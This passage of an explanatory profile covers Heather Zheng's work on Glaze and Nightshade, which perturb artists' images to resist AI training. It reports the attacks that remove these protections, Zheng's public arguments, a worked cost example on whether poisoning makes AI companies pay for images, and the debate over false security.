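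In 2025, Foerster and colleagues published LightShed, a method for removing this kind of protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed can detect protected pictures and reconstruct the perturbation accurately enough to remove it. It worked on Glaze and on perturbations like Nightshade's, including when a picture had more than one kind of protection. The Nightshade paper had argued that the tool would still be useful if poisoned pictures could be detected, because developers would have to leave them out, which is what many artists want. That argument no longer holds if developers can clean the pictures instead.

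*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models are enough to defeat these protections, whereas LightShed needs a model trained for the purpose.

### Versions, limits and use

The team released Glaze in March 2023. That August, it added WebGlaze, a free online version for artists without powerful computers. The current version of Glaze is 2.2. Its announcement, in The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, mentions support for newer graphics cards but no new protection.

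The project's website repeats the Fawkes paper's warning about future methods. It adds that the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and that Glaze does little to protect styles that generators can already imitate, such as Van Gogh's. Its list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and the one by Hönig and colleagues, but not LightShed.

People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and they downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Zhao's 2026 biography gives a combined total of more than 13 million downloads. These numbers show high demand, but they can include the same person downloading several versions, and they don't measure whether the tools protected anyone. The published Nightshade experiments used models that the team trained or updated itself, so they cannot show whether artists' poisoned pictures have affected a commercial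 generator.

According to The Glaze Project, the Glaze paper won a Distinguished Paper Award and the 2023 Internet Defense Prize from USENIX, a computing association. Glaze also won a 2023 Chicago Innovation Award and a special mention in *TIME* magazine's list of the year's best inventions. MIT Technology Review named Shan its Innovator of the Year in 2024.

### Zheng's part

Zheng is fourth of six authors on the Glaze paper, fifth of six on the Nightshade paper and third of four on the reply to IMPRESS. Zhao is last on all three. Zheng is also listed before Zhao, who is again last, on a 2024 paper about protecting video from style mimicry, which Josephine Passananti wrote with them and two others. The author order fits the account in which Zhao took on Glaze and Shan led the technical work.

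The implosion paper is the exception, with Zheng listed last. But its five authors are in alphabetical order, as the faculty members are on the sensing papers, so her position is weak evidence that she led it. The papers show that she took part in the research at each stage, from the first version of Glaze to the defence against its critics and the theory of why Nightshade works, but they do not identify any particular idea, experiment or proof as hers.

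## How Zheng explains the tools in public

Zheng discussed the tools at length in two podcasts in 2024. In June she was the only guest on *Poisoning AI and Putting Privacy First with Heather Zheng*, an interview for The Good Robot, a series on technology and feminism. In August she and Zhao appeared on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, and UChicago News published the transcript.

Zheng starts with the person who has the least control over a technology. On Big Brains, she said the lab always tries to help the user, whom she called "the weakest part". Some AI companies let artists opt out of training, but she told The Good Robot that nobody can force a company to respect an opt-out and that it is hard to check whether it has. She wants people to be able to protect themselves without waiting for companies or lawmakers.

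Zheng often talks about cost and ease of use. Investors offered to fund the bracelet of silence, but the team published the design so that anyone could build one cheaply. A designer later made a version that hangs around the neck. Glaze and Nightshade are free, but Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who uses both, says in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* that treating a single image can take hours.

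### From art to identity

Discussing AI's effect on artists on Big Brains, Zheng said "everybody's going to suffer the same thing" and gave text, voice, movement and choreography as examples.

Movement is the example closest to her other research. She told The Good Robot about an attack that works out what people are typing from a video of their hands. The camera can be 10 or 20 metres away, and the keyboard can be out of view. The software has no earlier recordings of the victim, so it learns from the video which movements go with which keys, and a language model helps it guess the words. Zheng said it can recover about 90% of the text after five to ten minutes of typing. The lab later did the same in virtual reality, where an avatar's fingers copy those of a user who may be at home, out of sight.

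The lab has also used differences in how people move to protect their logins. People can change a stolen password, but "we only have one face, or ten fingers," Zheng said. The lab instead uses electrical muscle stimulation, in which a weak current makes the fingers or arm move. To log someone in, the system sends a pattern of current and checks the resulting movement. Muscle, fat and skin vary, so the same pattern moves each person differently. The system can generate millions of patterns and use each one only once, so a thief cannot get in with a recording of an earlier login. Zheng hopes the method will help people who cannot remember passwords do things such as unlock a wheelchair.

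Zheng spoke at TEDxChicago on 26 September 2025. Her talk is titled *How artists can protect their work from AI*, but the organisers' description is mostly about identity, which they define as the sum of a person's knowledge, experiences and actions. They ask how people can protect their identity, and that of later generations, in a world full of AI generators. Their answer is for people to change how they share data online. The event's page about her, *Dr. Heather Zheng*, adds that invisible changes to digital content can shift the balance of power and create incentives for ethical AI. These are the organisers' summaries, so the wording may not be hers.

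If the goal is to protect identity, an artist's style is one example of something everyone has. But changing what people share protects only what they choose to post. A person typing in an airport cannot add a perturbation to a stranger's video. For typing in public, Zheng suggested a physical shield, which she admitted was "weird".

### Nightshade as a "copyright enforcer"

On Big Brains, Zheng called Nightshade a "copyright enforcer" and said its purpose was not to stop people from training image generators. A company that takes pictures without permission has to find and remove the poisoned ones, or its model will suffer. If enough artists use Nightshade, she argued, this costs more than paying for the pictures. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she said. Zhao makes the same economic argument in Scientific American, so the interviews do not show which of them thought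 of it.

Her assurance to ethical developers holds only if they receive clean files. An artist who sells a licence can supply the untreated original, but a website that licenses its users' uploads may have only the poisoned copies, which would damage a paying customer's model too. The term "copyright enforcer" also implies that training on copyrighted pictures without permission is illegal, which US courts have not settled.

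Paying for pictures is cheaper for AI companies than taking them without permission only if many artists use Nightshade, detecting the poison is expensive, and the companies have no cheap source of unpoisoned pictures. An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact.

Suppose a company wants a million new pictures. Licences cost $1 each. Taking the pictures from the web is free, but so many are poisoned that training on them is certain to spoil the model, and repeating the training costs $3 million. Scanning costs one cent per picture and cuts the risk of a spoiled model to 10%. The company can also pay 20 cents each for pictures from before Nightshade existed.

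| Company's choice | Calculation (invented numbers) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pictures without checking them | 100% × $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Buy licences for the new pictures | 1,000,000 × $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Take the pictures and scan them | 1,000,000 × $0.01 + 10% × $3,000,000 | $310,000 |
| Buy older pictures | 1,000,000 × $0.20 | $200,000 |

Zheng is right that the company will buy licences if it has neither a scanner nor older pictures. If it has a cheap scanner, it would rather take the pictures than pay $1 for each. Nightshade still helps the artists a little, because the company would now pay up to 31 cents for a picture that used to be free. If older pictures work just as well, it will pay no more than 20 cents.

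Nightshade is probably not used widely enough to affect how image generators depict most subjects. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports more than 2 million downloads by March 2025. If each download came from a different person who had posted ten pictures treated with Nightshade, there would be 20 million poisoned pictures, or about 0.3% of the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B, a collection used to train image generators. Spread evenly across subjects, that is well below the roughly 2% needed in the lab's tests, although artists might reach 2% for subjects they paint often, such as dragons.

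Posts on Reddit also suggest that poisoning is a minority tactic. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 25 subreddits for actions against AI, such as blocking the software that collects training data. In the subreddits devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. Altering images to disguise them from AI was much more common. The researchers counted actions that people discussed or reported, so the results are only a rough guide to how many pictures people poisoned.

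Protection appears to be easy to detect in images. LightShed, the outside researchers' method for removing protection, detected 93.8% of pictures treated with Nightshade and 50% of those treated with Glaze, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. LightShed detected every picture treated with both, the combination that Zhao recommended to Zakuga.

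The condition may hold better for text and code. Zhang and colleagues tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty material to the programs that collect training data. They found invented facts, misused commands or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples, yet 93.6% passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Those filters mainly check a document's format, so a filter designed to find poison, as LightShed was, might catch more of it.

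Zhao argued on Big Brains that companies need new material for every update, and that if artists replaced old pictures on their websites with poisoned versions, the companies would collect those too. But companies can keep using clean copies they collected before Nightshade existed. Zhao also said that AI models were reaching their peak because there was too little data left to improve them. Models have improved greatly since August 2024, so a shortage of data has been less of an obstacle than he expected.

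Even a company that decides to pay may not pay much. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models the trade in training data and finds that AI firms' market power discourages people from creating new work. It also finds that creators whose work is least like other people's lose the most. Zhao described a similar imbalance on Big Brains, where he said that small websites have to choose between a small fee and having companies take their data for nothing. He expects poisoned data to give the websites a stronger negotiating position.

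### What has made AI companies pay

Lawsuits can also make taking pictures more expensive, and a scanner doesn't reduce that cost. In the invented example, a 10% chance of paying $10 million in damages would add $1 million to the expected cost of taking and scanning the pictures, bringing the total to $1.31 million. The $1 licences would then be cheaper.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The settlement does not establish that companies must pay to train on works they obtained lawfully. In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, an exception in US law that permits some copying without a licence, although one of them said such copying would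 often be illegal.

LightBox Expo's 2026 biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, lists Zhao as a technical expert in the Anthropic case. He may therefore have helped the authors, but Nightshade cannot have poisoned the books because it alters only images.

Other payments have come from contracts. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites 2024 reports that Reddit had made $203 million by licensing its data and that Google had signed a $60 million deal with Reddit. It also cites OpenAI's 2023 agreement to license news stories from the Associated Press. Nightshade probably did not cause these deals, since they were mainly for text and the lab released the program only in early 2024. The money from Reddit's licensing went to the company, not to the users who had written the posts.

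### The dispute over false security

On Big Brains, Zheng also said that the tools give artists hope, let them keep posting their work, and provide time for law and policy to change.

In Heikkilä's November 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London warned that the tools could give artists a false sense of security. Tramèr co-authored both the 2021 study that defeated Fawkes and the 2024 study that weakened Glaze. Zhao compared the tools with spam filters, which are useful though imperfect.

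The comparison with spam filters only partly fits. When a spam filter fails, the user sees the spam, and an update can catch the next message. But artists may never find out that someone has trained a model on their protected pictures, and updating Glaze cannot change copies that other people already have.

Whether imperfect protection does harm depends on what the artist would have done without it. Many artists have to post online to find work. For them, Glaze takes some time and slightly changes the picture, but any protection is a gain. But an artist who would otherwise have kept a picture offline is worse off if they post it because they trust Glaze, and Glaze then fails. This could affect many people, because many artists in the lab's survey expected to post less.

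Zheng makes fairly modest claims for the tools. She said on Big Brains that they offer "a certain level of hope", and told Scientific American that Nightshade had proved artists "don't have to be powerless". In the same article, Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, warned that the tools are not future-proof. He, Zheng and Zhao agree that artists will need clearer copyright law and new legislation. Zakuga seems to understand the limits too, and calls the tools "the best solution we have now", though other artists may expect more of them.

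### Zheng's public role and Zhao's

Zhao is the more public of the two. He does most of the talking on Big Brains, and TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI includes an entry for him alone, *Ben Zhao* (2024). Zheng told The Good Robot that Glaze was one of Zhao's "master ideas", though she also described the projects as joint work.

Zhao also does most of the lab's visible political work. He testified to the Illinois legislature in November 2023. In December 2025 he wrote on the Glaze Project's account on Bluesky, a social network, that he had testified again, using code and test results to show that data privacy is possible at scale. Later that month the account announced ETCH, a nonprofit that advocates for human creativity and ethical AI. Zhao is its founder and president. According to LightBox Expo, he also works with state legislators in California and Illinois on AI laws.

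The description of Zheng's TEDx talk is about individuals controlling their own data, while UChicago CS's *Can We Authenticate Human Creativity* describes a talk in which Zhao proposes a way to certify that people made a work of art.

Zheng often talks about children. She showed a Chicago magazine reporter a poster that one of her and Zhao's daughters made for school, which reads "Don't Generate My Life". She worries that children surrounded by generated material will see no reason to study art, and says she would rather see the tools as a way to tell young people "that they have agency".

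Zheng and Zhao describe their colleagues' reactions differently. She told The Good Robot that other computer scientists had been very supportive. Zhao told Chicago magazine that conversations at research conferences could be awkward, in a field where Google, Meta and other companies investing in generative AI fund much of the research. When the magazine asked Zheng about people who disliked the lab's work, she shook her head and returned to the poster.

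At the end of the Big Brains episode, the host asked Zheng and Zhao what they would be discussing in two or three years. Zheng's "dream answer" was that nobody would need Glaze or Nightshade any more. Zhao hoped to be talking about advances in robotics. Earlier, he too had said he would love new laws to make the tools unnecessary, after mentioning Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, and similar bills in New York and California. In November 2026, just over two years after the episode, The Glaze Project still offered Glaze for download, and LightBox Expo's notice for a panel with Zhao credited his team with another tool, Hemlock.
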